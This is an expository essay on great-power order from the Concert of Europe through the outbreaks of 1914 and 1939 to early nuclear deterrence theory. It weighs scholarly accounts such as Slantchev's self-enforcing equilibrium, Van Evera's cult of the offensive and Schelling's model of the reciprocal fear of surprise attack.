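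The political scientist Jennifer Mitzen puts more weight on the meetings. She argues that when governments make a joint commitment in front of one another, they have to justify their actions by it, which holds them to a common purpose that none would keep to alone. Lascurettes quotes her argument that the leaders of 1815 did not trust the new borders to keep the peace, so they added the article on consultation. The meetings were public only in a limited sense, though. Müller notes that outsiders learned almost nothing of what happened in them and that the minutes took a long time to appear.

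### Slantchev's self-enforcing equilibrium

Slantchev assumes that the powers of 1815 wanted much the same things as those of 1750 and asks why they behaved so differently. He argues that the Vienna settlement was a self-enforcing equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no state can do better by changing its own behavior, given what it expects the others to do. The equilibrium is self-enforcing if states punish offenders out of self-interest, without needing a court, police force or sense of duty.

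For this to work, every state must be either satisfied or deterred. A threat deters only if the state making it would want to carry it out and could do enough harm by doing so. Whether it would want to depends partly on where the threatened territory is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose France would gain 5 from taking a territory unopposed but lose 10 if Britain fought, and Britain would lose 4 by fighting. If the territory is Belgium, and Britain would lose 8 by letting France take it, Britain will fight, and France, knowing this, will stay out. If it is a tiny German principality, and Britain would lose only 1 by letting France take it, Britain will do nothing and France can take it.

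Eighteenth-century Europe was full of such principalities. Austria and Prussia also had scattered lands that were hard to defend and tempting to seize. Armies could rarely win a decisive victory, and when one state gained, custom entitled the others to compensation. As a result, whatever settlement the states reached, some coalition could undo it, and no state could credibly promise to respect it.

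Napoleon had eliminated most of the small German states, so the victors could redraw the borders of central Europe. They placed medium-sized states around France that could defend themselves better than the old principalities, and whose conquest would alarm more of the great powers. The bargaining at Vienna was brutal, but Slantchev thinks the brutality helped, because each power got roughly what it could have won by force.

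| Power | Soldiers in 1816 | Main gains in 1815 | Why it did not upset the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 800,000 | Most of Poland | It had what it wanted in Europe |
| Britain | 255,000 | Naval bases, friendly states along the North Sea | It wanted no land on the continent |
| Austria | 220,000 | Lombardy and Venetia | It depended on the settlement for protection |
| France | 132,000 | Lenient terms and a place among the powers | Medium-sized states surrounded it, with stronger powers behind them |
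| Prussia | 130,000 | The Rhineland and part of Saxony | It lay between France and Russia |

No state had promised to defend the whole Vienna settlement. A British memorandum of 1818 stated that the treaties created no such duty, and that enforcement would fall to whichever injured states chose to defend their own rights. Slantchev regards this as a strength, because a duty on every state to resist every offense would have encouraged states to leave the resistance to others, which had helped Napoleon. Under the settlement, the states that stood to lose were the ones that resisted, as Britain and France did over Belgium.

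### What evidence could decide between them

All of these accounts predict peace, so the peace is not evidence for one over another. Slantchev says it would count against his account if Britain or Russia had tried to overturn the settlement in Europe, if France or Prussia had changed a border without meeting resistance, or if statesmen had shown no concern about how a new border would affect the powers' incentives. He finds none of these before 1854. France and Prussia did test the settlement, as he expects deterred states to do, but they backed down when they met resistance. France backed down in 1831 and 1840, and in 1850 Austria forced Prussia to drop its plan for a German union under Prussian leadership.

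The norms account is strongest where a power could safely have taken something and did not. In 1829, at the end of a war with the Ottoman Empire, a Russian army came close to Constantinople. Rendall (2006), in *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe*, shows from Russian documents that Nicholas and his foreign minister, Karl Nesselrode, expected no immediate resistance from Britain or France. They stopped anyway, mostly for selfish reasons. They believed that Russia had enough land, that a weak Ottoman Empire made a better neighbor than whatever might replace it, and that a conquest would in time unite the other powers and start a general war. In 1822, however, Alexander had explained his restraint over Greece by the need for unity among the European governments, which is much closer to Schroeder's view. Rendall concludes that the powers both deterred one another and restrained themselves,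 and he credits cautious leaders for the self-restraint.

The revolutions of 1848 offer another test, because they removed the last of the statesmen who had made the settlement. If the peace had rested mainly on lessons those men had learned from Napoleon, it should have weakened when they left. But Russia, with British and French backing, still made Prussia halt a war against Denmark over the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein. When nearly the same quarrel returned in 1864, Russia no longer defended the settlement, and Prussia and Austria took the duchies. The comparison fits Slantchev's account very well. It does not quite refute Schroeder's, since the Crimean War had damaged the habit of consultation as well as Russia's willingness to act.

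On the whole, Slantchev's theory works best for central Europe, where borders gave the powers clear reasons to resist one another. It explains less well why Russia showed restraint toward the Ottomans, whose lands the 1815 settlement did not cover. He answers that Russia did not want to wreck a European order that suited it. This is plausible, but calling a power "satisfied" can explain almost any restraint. He partly avoids this problem by judging Russia's satisfaction from what it won in 1815 rather than from its later behavior.

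### Was the Concert a myth?

Korina Kagan, in *The Myth of the European Concert* (1998), studied how the powers handled the Ottoman Empire between 1821 and 1841. She found that they pursued their own interests, with little sign that norms or institutions restrained them. She wrote that the Concert was the leading example of a security institution that worked, so her findings "deprive institutionalism of its strongest case in the security area."

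Lindley accepts much of this. He finds plenty of threats and war scares in the Concert's first crises, and hardly any norm except the habit of meeting. But he thinks the meetings still helped, because they let the powers threaten each other faster and more clearly. Five states that can talk only in pairs need ten meetings for each to speak to all the others. At Vienna, according to Lindley, Britain, Austria and France revealed their secret alliance the day after they made it, in time to influence the dispute over Saxony. He compares this with the slow diplomacy before the first partition of Poland in 1772, when the powers had no such forum.

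Lascurettes replies that Kagan and other skeptics have trouble explaining why leaders talked and acted so differently from their predecessors. Müller points out that the Concert sometimes denied a great power what it wanted, even in a dispute with a small state. When Prussia and Switzerland quarreled over Neuchâtel, France and Britain mediated, and the Swiss kept the territory.

Kagan's evidence also comes from the region where the Concert was weakest. She shows that the powers remained self-interested, which Slantchev never denied, but she does not show that the settlement in western and central Europe had no effect.

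### Two dominant powers and no hegemon

Schroeder describes the Concert as a "dual hegemony," British in the west and Russian in the east. If he is right, counting it among orders without a hegemon may seem wrong.

But neither Britain nor Russia could set and enforce the rules for all the others. Nicholas wanted to crush the Belgian revolt but could not get his army there, and his protest in 1832 did not stop Britain and France. Britain could not prevent the French invasion of Spain. Neither could force the other to do anything important, because Britain had the stronger navy and Russia the stronger army. Together they could settle a great deal, as they did in 1840, but they were rivals in the Near East and their interests often differed. Slantchev adds that Britain had largely withdrawn from continental affairs by 1822, and that Russia did not use the opportunity to bully Austria.

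The Concert therefore had no hegemon, but its members were very unequal in power. It worked while its two strongest members were content. It would not necessarily have worked among evenly matched powers, or with a very strong member that was dissatisfied.

### Who paid for the peace

Small states lost their say in decisions but became more secure. When the king of Saxony protested at losing his land, the powers' representatives told him that they had come for his consent, not his opinion. Lascurettes reports that no European state disappeared between 1815 and 1859, a much better record than the eighteenth century's, although Austria annexed the Free City of Cracow in 1846. The congress itself had also disposed of several states at the start, giving Genoa to Sardinia, leaving Venice to Austria and not restoring Poland.

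People who wanted a constitution or a nation of their own did worse. Besides its campaign in Naples, Austria put down risings in Modena, Parma and the Papal States, and Russia crushed the Poles in 1831. Some, including the Greeks and the Belgians, succeeded, but only when the great powers could agree on a new state that would not upset the settlement.

Schroeder argues that this repression weakened the peace as well. Austria's chancellor, Metternich, and his allies treated the German, Italian and Polish arrangements of 1815 as fixed, although they could have developed. The Concert could still manage crises but could no longer deal with the grievances that caused them. Many liberals came to see the treaties as a tool of the police.

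### 1848 and the Crimean War

Those grievances led to revolutions across Europe in 1848. The revolutions drove Metternich from Vienna and turned France into a republic, whose president, Napoleon's nephew Louis Napoleon, soon made himself Emperor Napoleon III. The new leaders had little experience of working with one another. They also had to pay more attention to public opinion, which Lascurettes thinks made it hard for them to compromise for the sake of unity. He believes the revolutions fatally damaged the order and the Crimean War was more a symptom. Slantchev thinks the war destroyed the order. The survival of the borders through 1848 supports him, as does Russia's conduct in 1849, when its army helped Austria defeat a revolution in Hungary and then went home.

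The Crimean War began in Ottoman territory, which the Vienna settlement had left out. The victors could not divide Ottoman land in 1815 because the Ottoman Empire had not fought in the wars against Napoleon and so was not a defeated power. *A Priceless Grace?* (2022), a study that uses Ottoman as well as European archives, examines how the sultan's government made its own decisions about the new order. The omission left Britain and Russia with no agreed borders there to keep them apart.

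According to Slantchev, Napoleon III could not overturn the 1815 settlement while Russia defended it, so he used a dispute over Christian rights in the Ottoman Empire to turn Russia against the other powers. In July 1853 Tsar Nicholas sent troops into the Ottoman provinces on the lower Danube, perhaps expecting Austria to support him and France to back down as it had in 1840. Diplomats in Vienna drafted a compromise, but it failed. The Ottomans declared war in October, and Britain and France joined them in March 1854. Austria stayed out of the fighting but made Russia leave the Danube provinces, which angered both sides.

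Russia lost, and the peace of 1856 barred it from keeping a fleet in the Black Sea. One historian whom Lascurettes quotes calls this a breach of the Concert's first law, not to "challenge or seek to humiliate another great power." Russia had been the 1815 settlement's strongest defender on land, but it now wanted to revise the peace of 1856 more than to preserve the borders of 1815, and it was ready to work with France to revise that peace.

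Müller dates the end of the Concert to 1914 because the powers kept holding conferences, and held more of them between 1849 and 1869 than in any other period. But after 1856 the conferences no longer had the backing of the same powers.

The settlement might not have lasted much longer in any case. It had matched each power's gains to its strength in 1815, when strength came mostly from land and people. Prussia had received the Rhineland, which looked like a poor exchange for what it wanted in Saxony and Poland. Half a century later, the Rhineland's coal and industry helped make Prussia strong enough to challenge both Austria and France.

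## 1854 to 1945: how the European order broke down

Otto von Bismarck, who became Prussia's chief minister in 1862, united Germany in three short wars, and in each one the other great powers stayed out. Prussia and Austria took Schleswig and Holstein from Denmark in 1864. In 1866 Prussia beat Austria in seven weeks while Napoleon III stood aside, expecting a long war that would weaken both. When Prussia and its German allies fought France in 1870, Russia stayed neutral and used the war to end the ban on its Black Sea fleet. Britain asked only that both sides keep out of Belgium.

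The new German Empire took Alsace and part of Lorraine from France in 1871. In the eighteenth century nearly any two powers could become allies, but after 1871 no French government could easily ally with Germany.

### From Bismarck's treaties to two blocs

Bismarck spent the next nineteen years keeping France without allies. He signed an alliance with Austria-Hungary in 1879, added Italy in 1882, and made a secret neutrality treaty with Russia in 1887. The terms were mostly defensive. Germany would help Austria-Hungary if Russia attacked, but would stay neutral if Austria-Hungary attacked Russia. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera 1984) argues that defensive alliances lower the risk of war, because an aggressor has to fight alone against many enemies.

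The arrangement broke down after Emperor Wilhelm II dismissed Bismarck in 1890. Wilhelm let Germany's treaty with Russia lapse, and by 1894 Russia and France were allies. Their agreement required both to mobilize at once if any member of the German-led alliance did so. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, though it did not promise to fight for either.

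Smith (2024) argues in *Until the Music Stopped* that this familiar story of hardening blocs leaves out a second Concert of Europe. He says the Congress of Berlin in 1878 committed seven powers, including the Ottoman Empire, to respect one another's territory. He credits that commitment with keeping the great powers at peace until Austria-Hungary broke it in 1908 by annexing Bosnia, which it had occupied for thirty years but which was still legally Ottoman. Smith's detailed cases, from Egypt and Bulgaria, all date from the 1880s, when Bismarck's treaties were also restraining the powers, so it is hard to tell how much the commitment added. His argument is stronger for 1908, when Russia objected to the annexation, Germany forced it to back down, and the Russians resolved not to let that happen again.

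Even in 1914 the blocs were looser than they look on a map. Italy, which was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary, stayed neutral when the war began and joined the other side in 1915.

### Counting battleships

Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898. Its naval minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, wanted it to be strong enough that Britain would not risk fighting it. In 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, which was so much faster and better armed than earlier battleships that it made them obsolete, including Britain's own. Both countries then measured naval strength mainly by the number of dreadnoughts, and Britain's lead in those was small.

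A battleship took two or three years to build and could not be hidden once finished, but the rate of building was much harder to see. The slowest parts to make were the guns, their mountings and the armor, and a country that stockpiled these could finish its ships early. In the winter of 1908–09 the British learned that the German arms firm Krupp had expanded its works and that German yards had contracts for ships the Reichstag had not yet funded. Tirpitz explained that he had placed two orders early to keep the price down. British ministers told Parliament in March 1909 that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. The government had planned to order four ships that year and perhaps four more later, but after a public outcry it ordered all eight.

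Germany had nine dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912. British observers had counted the existing ships correctly but badly misjudged how fast Germany would build more. Britain proposed that each country's naval attachés inspect the other's shipyards, but the two governments never agreed on terms.

The naval race between Britain and Germany did much to push Britain toward France and Russia, but it did not start the war. Germany moved money from its navy to its army after 1912, and Britain entered the war with a naval lead of roughly three to two.

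### The July crisis

In the summer of 1914, the powers went from an assassination to a general war in a little over five weeks. The times given here for mobilization orders come from Van Evera.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 June | A Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne in Sarajevo |
| 5–6 July | Germany promised to support Austria against Serbia |
| 23 July | Austria gave Serbia 48 hours to accept an ultimatum |
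| 25 July | Serbia accepted most of the terms; Austria broke off relations; Russia and France began secret preparations |
| 28 July | Austria declared war on Serbia |
| 29 July | Russia ordered a partial mobilization, against Austria only |
| 30 July | Russia ordered general mobilization at 6 p.m. |
| 31 July | Berlin had confirmation at 11:45 a.m. and began its own preparations at 1 p.m. |
| 1 August | Germany mobilized, declared war on Russia and entered Luxembourg |
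| 3–4 August | Germany declared war on France and invaded Belgium; Britain declared war on Germany |

In July 1914, Austria prepared its ultimatum in secret because it and Germany wanted to present the other powers with a fait accompli. This used up most of the time available for diplomacy before anyone else knew there was a crisis. On 6 July, a senior official at the British Foreign Office wrote that there was "no very urgent and pressing question" in Europe. Once Austria delivered the ultimatum, diplomats had only twelve days to prevent a general war.

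Mobilization then shortened the time further. The continental armies kept most of their men in reserve and could multiply their strength in about two weeks by calling up these reservists and moving them to the frontier by rail. A country that started late would face a full-strength enemy before its own army was fully assembled. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, told his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed.

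Such fears mattered more because some leaders doubted that they would notice a rival's mobilization at once. In 1912 Austria had mobilized troops near the Russian border without Russian intelligence finding out. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, feared that Germany could also mobilize secretly, and he thought that Russia could too. According to one account, officials at his ministry were stupefied when the German ambassador walked in carrying one of the red posters that announced the Russian call-up.

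Governments usually picked up signs of a rival's secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two. Van Evera calculates that a government could gain at most two to four days by starting first, but leaders thought that even one to three days would matter.

The military plans also left few choices between doing nothing and preparing for a general war. After Russia announced that it would mobilize only against Austria, its generals told Sazonov that they had no plan for this, and that improvising one would wreck the railway timetables they needed against Germany. Germany's plan was even less flexible, because its troops had to seize the Belgian rail junction at Liège before the Belgians could prepare the defenses there or blow up the tunnels and bridges. The attack had to begin almost as soon as Germany mobilized, so Germany, unlike the other powers, could not mobilize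 and keep negotiating. It also had to be a surprise, so the generals may have hidden it even from the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, did not know that German mobilization meant war, and he spent the last days of July on proposals that assumed talks could continue after the armies had mobilized.

### Did leaders overrate attack?

Van Evera blames much of this on a "cult of the offensive." By 1914 machine guns, barbed wire and fast-firing rifles gave defenders a large advantage, and railways let them rush troops to any threatened point. European armies still planned to attack, even though the wars in South Africa and Manchuria had shown how effective entrenched troops could be.

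Some of their reasoning was bad. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied commander, argued that better guns favored the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders, and with guns that fire ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. But the ratio stays two to one, and men in a trench are much harder to hit than men running toward it.

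The political scientist Jack Snyder reached similar conclusions and looked to the armies for the source of the belief. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder 1990) summarizes two explanations. Armies outside civilian control tend to favor offensive strategies, and most Europeans drew their idea of war from recent European wars, which had often been short and decisive.

Van Evera thinks that if leaders had understood the strength of the defense, Russia could have waited before mobilizing and Germany could have mobilized without attacking. The quarrel between Austria and Serbia would then probably have stayed minor. His argument draws on the theory that war is more likely when attackers have the advantage, which scholars had built partly from the events of 1914. Levy and Vasquez warn in *The Outbreak of the First World War* that a case used to build a theory is a poor test of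 it.

Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, rejects the argument for Germany, where it matters most. He holds that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent, expecting it to be long and bloody. He also denies that they attacked because they feared their enemies would move first.

Lieber's article relies heavily on the historian Stig Förster, who found that senior German officers expected a war of attrition if they did not win quickly. The officers who best understood this danger were among the keenest to fight. Germany also decided not to invade the Netherlands because a neutral neighbor would give it access to overseas trade, which would hardly matter in a war of a few weeks. Lieber also uses Terence Zuber, who argued that the Schlieffen Plan for a quick victory over France was never a real war plan. It used units that did not exist, and Zuber thought General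 Schlieffen wrote it in 1905 to persuade the government to pay for a larger army. Critics reply that later German plans kept many of its aims.

The generals probably did not all agree. According to 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, Schlieffen believed that Germany could beat France within weeks, while his successor, Helmuth von Moltke, came to expect a long war. Lieber's evidence weakens the idea that Germany stumbled into war under an illusion much more than it weakens Van Evera's account of Russia and France, whose leaders did believe that each day mattered.

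### Germany's fear of Russia in 1917

A government can expect a terrible war and still start one if it thinks a later war would be worse. In 1913 and 1914 Russia adopted a program to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent over four years, and was building railways in Poland that would bring troops to the German border much faster. German leaders expected to be at a serious disadvantage by about 1917.

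Many of them said so. On 18 July the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote that Russia would be ready in a few years and would then crush Germany with its numbers. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shirk the conflict "if the conflict should offer itself." Moltke had wanted war "the sooner the better" since at least 1912. Austrian ministers made the same argument about Serbia and Russia. During the war Bethmann conceded that it had been preventive "in a certain sense." Later German statements are less reliable, because Germans then had an interest in presenting the war as self-defense, but Jagow's letter and many similar statements predate the war.

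This is the commitment problem that Fearon illustrated with Germany in 1914. Van Evera thinks that only people who overrated attack could have found Russia's growth so alarming, because good defenses would have held off even a much larger army. Lieber's evidence suggests otherwise. Manpower, money and railways decide a war of attrition, so a general who expected one had even more reason to worry about Russia.

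Fearon's other explanation for war is private information. States know their own strength and intentions better than their rivals do, and they often gain by hiding or exaggerating them. The two sides may therefore disagree about who would win or who would fight. Britain's first clear warning to Germany that it would fight came very late, partly because the British government was divided. Germany could not explain that its mobilization meant war without drawing attention to Liège.

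The value of better information in 1914 depends on whether Germany expected Britain to stay neutral, which scholars dispute. Jagow said on 26 July that he was sure of British neutrality, and Van Evera believes that Germany tried to draw back after 29 July, when it realized its mistake. Lieber replies that Germany had been nearly certain since 1911 or 1912 that Britain would join a continental war, and had planned for it. If he is right, an earlier British warning would probably have changed little.

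Germany was not alone in thinking that the moment was favorable. An H-Diplo/ISSF forum (2017) discusses the historian Marc Trachtenberg's argument that Russian and French leaders thought about preventive war in similar ways. The French general staff had concluded in 1912 that a war starting in the Balkans would suit France because it would tie down Austria's army. The commitment problem explains why a declining power attacks, but not why its rivals should also be confident. Fearon's private information, or wishful thinking, explains their confidence better.

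### Were the allies of 1914 chained together?

Kenneth Waltz argued that among several great powers, states tend to make one of two opposite mistakes. In buck-passing, a state leaves others to confront a threat. In chain-ganging, it follows a reckless ally into war because it could not survive the ally's defeat. Waltz used chain-ganging to explain 1914 and buck-passing to explain the 1930s, but his theory could not predict which mistake states would make. Christensen and Snyder propose that it depends on whether leaders believe attack or defense has the advantage. Leaders who expect an ally to fall within weeks have to help it immediately, while those who expect it to hold out can wait.

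Russia's behavior in 1914 fits this well. Germany sent most of its army west, so Russia could have finished mobilizing while France did the fighting. But Russia's generals feared that France would collapse before their army was ready, so they invaded East Prussia early, without all their supply trains. Germany moved two army corps from the west to meet them, which may have helped France a little. The Germans destroyed a Russian army of about 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Britain, which was safer behind the Channel, sent only about four divisions at first.

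France fits the theory less well. In a crisis over Serbia in 1912, Russian ministers repeatedly pressed the French premier, Raymond Poincaré, to say that France would not support them, because they wanted an excuse to back down. He told them that if Russia went to war, France would too. Christensen and Snyder count this as chain-ganging, even though France was urging its ally forward rather than being dragged along. *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) argues that the theory's logic is flawed and that 1914 is not an example of it. The alliances probably explain how far the war spread better than why it began.

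### Ranking the causes of 1914

Any ranking is provisional. Historians have argued about 1914 for more than a century, and 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes each consensus so far as "fragile and short-lived."

The preventive motive in Germany and Austria has the best support. Leaders stated it before the war as well as after, and it is compatible with both Van Evera's view that Germany narrowly preferred peace to a world war and Lieber's view that it did not. Secrecy and the hurry to mobilize have the next best support. They explain how a Balkan war became a European one within a week, and historians can trace them almost by the hour. But Van Evera himself thinks the war was preemptive only "in some modest measure," and that Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilization, before the general mobilization.

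The belief in the offensive ranks third because the evidence for it is good for France and Russia but disputed for Germany, which made the most important decisions. Chain-ganging is an even weaker cause of the outbreak. The naval race ranks last because it was already slowing down, though Britain might have found it easier to stay neutral without it.

### Passing the buck in the 1930s

The First World War killed about nine million soldiers. It stopped Germany from dominating Europe, but it also broke up Austria-Hungary and brought a communist government to power in Russia. American troops had helped to win the war, but the United States then brought them home and refused to guarantee the peace.

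Adolf Hitler took power in Germany in 1933 and overturned the settlement one step at a time. He sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland in 1936, annexed Austria in March 1938 and then demanded the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. Britain and France gave them to him at Munich that September. When he invaded Poland a year later, they declared war. Christensen and Snyder show how much worse their position had become:

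| | September 1938 | September 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| German divisions available in the west | 8 | 35 |
| Bunkers in Germany's western defenses | 517 | 11,283 |
| Czechoslovak divisions facing Germany | 34 | 0 |

Powell (2006) treats Munich as a bargain over something that affects future bargaining power. A state that gives this up to avoid a war is weaker in the next dispute. Germany gained Czechoslovakia's arms factories and no longer had to face the Czechoslovak army. Britain did benefit from the year's delay, which it used to build fighter aircraft.

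Christensen and Snyder argue that the memory of the trenches had persuaded leaders that attack was hopeless, just when tanks and aircraft were making it easier. Britain relied on France to hold Germany and planned to send only a small army. France left the route through Belgium without strong fortifications, partly so that Britain would have to help defend it. Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, signed a pact with Hitler in August 1939. He expected Germany and the western powers to exhaust each other, much as Napoleon III had expected of Prussia and Austria in 1866. Instead, France fell in six weeks in 1940, and Stalin complained to his colleagues about how little resistance the western powers had put up.

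Faith in the defense was sometimes an excuse. The French commander, Maurice Gamelin, told his government that an attack on Germany's western defenses would be another Somme, one of the bloodiest battles of the previous war. In the same month he told the British prime minister that a joint attack would surely succeed. Christensen and Snyder admit that the wish to pass the buck often shaped such estimates. They also dismiss ideology too quickly by pointing out that republican France had allied with the tsar. The tsar had not called for revolution in France, and he had not just killed or imprisoned thousands of his own officers, as Stalin did in 1937 and 1938. French and British leaders had reasons to doubt the Soviet Union that were unrelated to their views on attack and defense.

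The evidence for buck-passing in the 1930s is stronger than the evidence for chain-ganging in 1914, because Soviet, French and British leaders all said they hoped others would bear most of the burden. Buck-passing better explains why Hitler got so far than why there was a war. He wanted to conquer eastern Europe, and even an early, united coalition might not have deterred him.

Hitler's own decisions largely created the coalition that defeated him, as Napoleon's invasion of Russia had helped create the coalition that defeated Napoleon. Hitler attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941 and declared war on the United States that December. By the time Germany and its ally Japan surrendered in 1945, the war had killed at least 60 million people. American and Soviet troops had met in the middle of Germany, and none of the old great powers of western and central Europe could on its own balance either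 the United States or the Soviet Union.

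## 1945 to 1972: how nuclear deterrence became mutual

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from August 1945, when it dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, until August 1949. Its position resembled the one Germany thought it was in before 1914. The American lead would shrink as soon as the Soviet Union built a bomb, so by Fearon's reasoning the United States had a motive to attack while it was ahead.

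### Why the United States did not use its monopoly

American planners saw this. According to the military historian Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread among them, though leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans were not supposed to strike first.

The military case for such a war was weak. In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, set up a committee to estimate what an atomic air offensive could achieve. According to the historian Holloway, the committee concluded in May 1949 that the Soviet Union could withstand atomic strikes on seventy of its cities. Meanwhile the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. The atomic monopoly did not make the United States a hegemon either. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year from June 1948, before it had a bomb of its own.

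The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, far sooner than Washington had thought possible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. The following April, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* considered four policies, including deliberately starting a war. It rejected war because bombs alone would not make the Soviet government surrender, and a long war would cripple Western Europe. It also argued that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" and that a satisfactory international order would be hard to build afterwards. It recommended a rapid military and economic build-up instead, while warning that Soviet nuclear strength could become disastrous for the West by 1954.

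The moral objections may have been sincere, but nobody can tell how much they mattered, because a preventive war also looked unlikely to succeed. The American monopoly is therefore weak evidence about how a state would behave if it could disarm a rival quickly and with few losses.

The same officials would accept an American attack in only one case, when a Soviet attack was already on its way or about to begin. A government that adopts this rule has to guess quickly whether its rival is about to attack, while the rival may be making the same guess about it.

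### Having bombs and being able to retaliate

By 1958 both countries had hydrogen bombs, and the launch of the satellite Sputnik had shown that Soviet rockets might soon reach American cities. Most commentators believed that nuclear war had become suicidal for both sides and therefore very unlikely. Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, disputed this in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He argued that a country deters an attack only with the weapons it could still use after suffering one.

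The journalist Richard Rovere thought ten American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with 10,000 missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers stood at ten separate places in very strong shelters, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a Soviet attack.

He listed six steps that a retaliating force must get through:

1. It has to operate for years in peacetime at a bearable cost, without serious accidents or false alarms.
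2. It has to survive the enemy's attack.
3. Its leaders have to decide to retaliate and get the order to the crews.
4. Its bombers or missiles have to reach enemy territory, with enough fuel to complete the mission.
5. They have to get past fighters and anti-aircraft or anti-missile defenses.
6. They have to destroy their targets even if the enemy has built shelters or evacuated its cities.

These losses compound. If 80 percent of a force got through each of the last five steps, only about a third would get through all five.

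Improving a force at one step often weakened it at another. Polaris, a submarine-launched missile the US Navy was developing, would be hard for an enemy to find but also hard to send orders to. It was small, so it could carry few decoys to confuse enemy defenses. Spreading bombers over more bases helped them survive, but a $16 million missile could destroy an unprotected squadron that cost about $500 million over five years. Even allowing for misses, Wohlstetter put the cost ratio at about ten to one in the attacker's favor.

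He also did not think the prospect of terrible losses would always prevent an attack. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. If its leaders feared a revolt in Eastern Europe or an American attack, they might conclude that striking first was the smaller risk.

American satellites soon showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans had feared. This meant the danger was less immediate than Wohlstetter had suggested, but it didn't affect his point that a large arsenal might be useless after a surprise attack.

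### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how fear alone could lead to such an attack. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he imagined a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same.

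He turned this into a game with the payoffs below. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| A attacks | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Peace is the best result for both. But suppose B will attack anyway with probability p, because of irrationality, a mistake, or aims that A has misread. A's expected payoff is (1 − p) − 0.5p, or 1 − 1.5p, if it holds back and 0.5(1 − p) if it attacks. Holding back is better as long as p is below 0.5. When p is 0.2, A expects 0.7 from holding back and 0.4 from attacking. When p is 0.8, A expects −0.2 from holding back and 0.1 from attacking, so it attacks.

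Schelling's general rule is that peace holds if p, the chance that a player will attack unprovoked, is below 1 − h for both players, where h is what an attacker gains by surprise and also what its victim loses. A 10 percent chance is enough to start a war if h is 0.9, but it takes a 90 percent chance if h is 0.1. Governments can seldom do much about how likely a rival thinks they are to attack, but they can lower h by protecting their weapons.

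He had expected the two sides' fears to feed on each other, but found that they don't when the players are calculating. If both know the basic probabilities, then either one player already has enough reason to attack or neither has anything more to fear. Fears do build up between nervous players, who become more likely to shoot as they get more frightened. Real governments in a crisis are probably somewhere in between, and they don't know p.

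His analysis also implies that a state can gain by making its rival safer. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, where if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

### What survives a first strike

A counterforce attack targets a rival's weapons to prevent retaliation. In a hypothetical case, a country has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker aims two warheads at each silo. If each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying its silo, the chance that a silo survives both is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so an average of 40 missiles are left.

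Suppose the country also has ten submarines with 16 missiles each, and the attacker has a 0.1 chance of finding and sinking each one before it can fire. On average, nine submarines survive, with 144 missiles. The submarines' share of the country's missiles rises from less than a seventh before the attack to more than three quarters after it. If the chance of finding and sinking each submarine rises to 0.9, one survives on average, with 16 missiles, and the country has 56 missiles left in total.

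These averages leave out how the losses might be linked. Finding one submarine might not help an attacker find the next, or a single breakthrough, such as a new sensor or a broken code, might reveal all ten at once.

| Chance of finding each submarine | Average missiles left at sea | Chance of losing all ten if the attacker must find them separately | Chance of losing all ten if one breakthrough reveals them all |
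|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 144 | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| 0.5 | 80 | About 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 16 | 35% | 90% |

Even fairly good search methods will probably miss a submarine or two if the chance of finding each one is independent of the others. But if detection is correlated, so that finding one submarine makes finding the rest more likely, the fleet can face a serious risk of total loss even when the average number of survivors is the same. The attacker may also know that it has made a breakthrough when the defender does not, so it can wait and strike only if the search succeeds, rather than gamble on a 10 percent chance.

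The attacker also faces correlated risks. If a shared guidance fault lowers each warhead's chance of destroying a silo from 0.8 to 0.6, 160 silos survive instead of 40. Nobody can rehearse an attack on that scale. A country that keeps bombers, silos and submarines is harder to disarm because one discovery or stroke of luck is unlikely to defeat all three.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) showed that large forces can be safer than small ones. He supposed that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs a little over 200 to reduce them to fewer than 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. When both sides have large forces, neither can easily build enough missiles to disarm the other, so neither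 has to panic when it falls slightly behind. Disarming to low numbers could therefore make a surprise attack more tempting.

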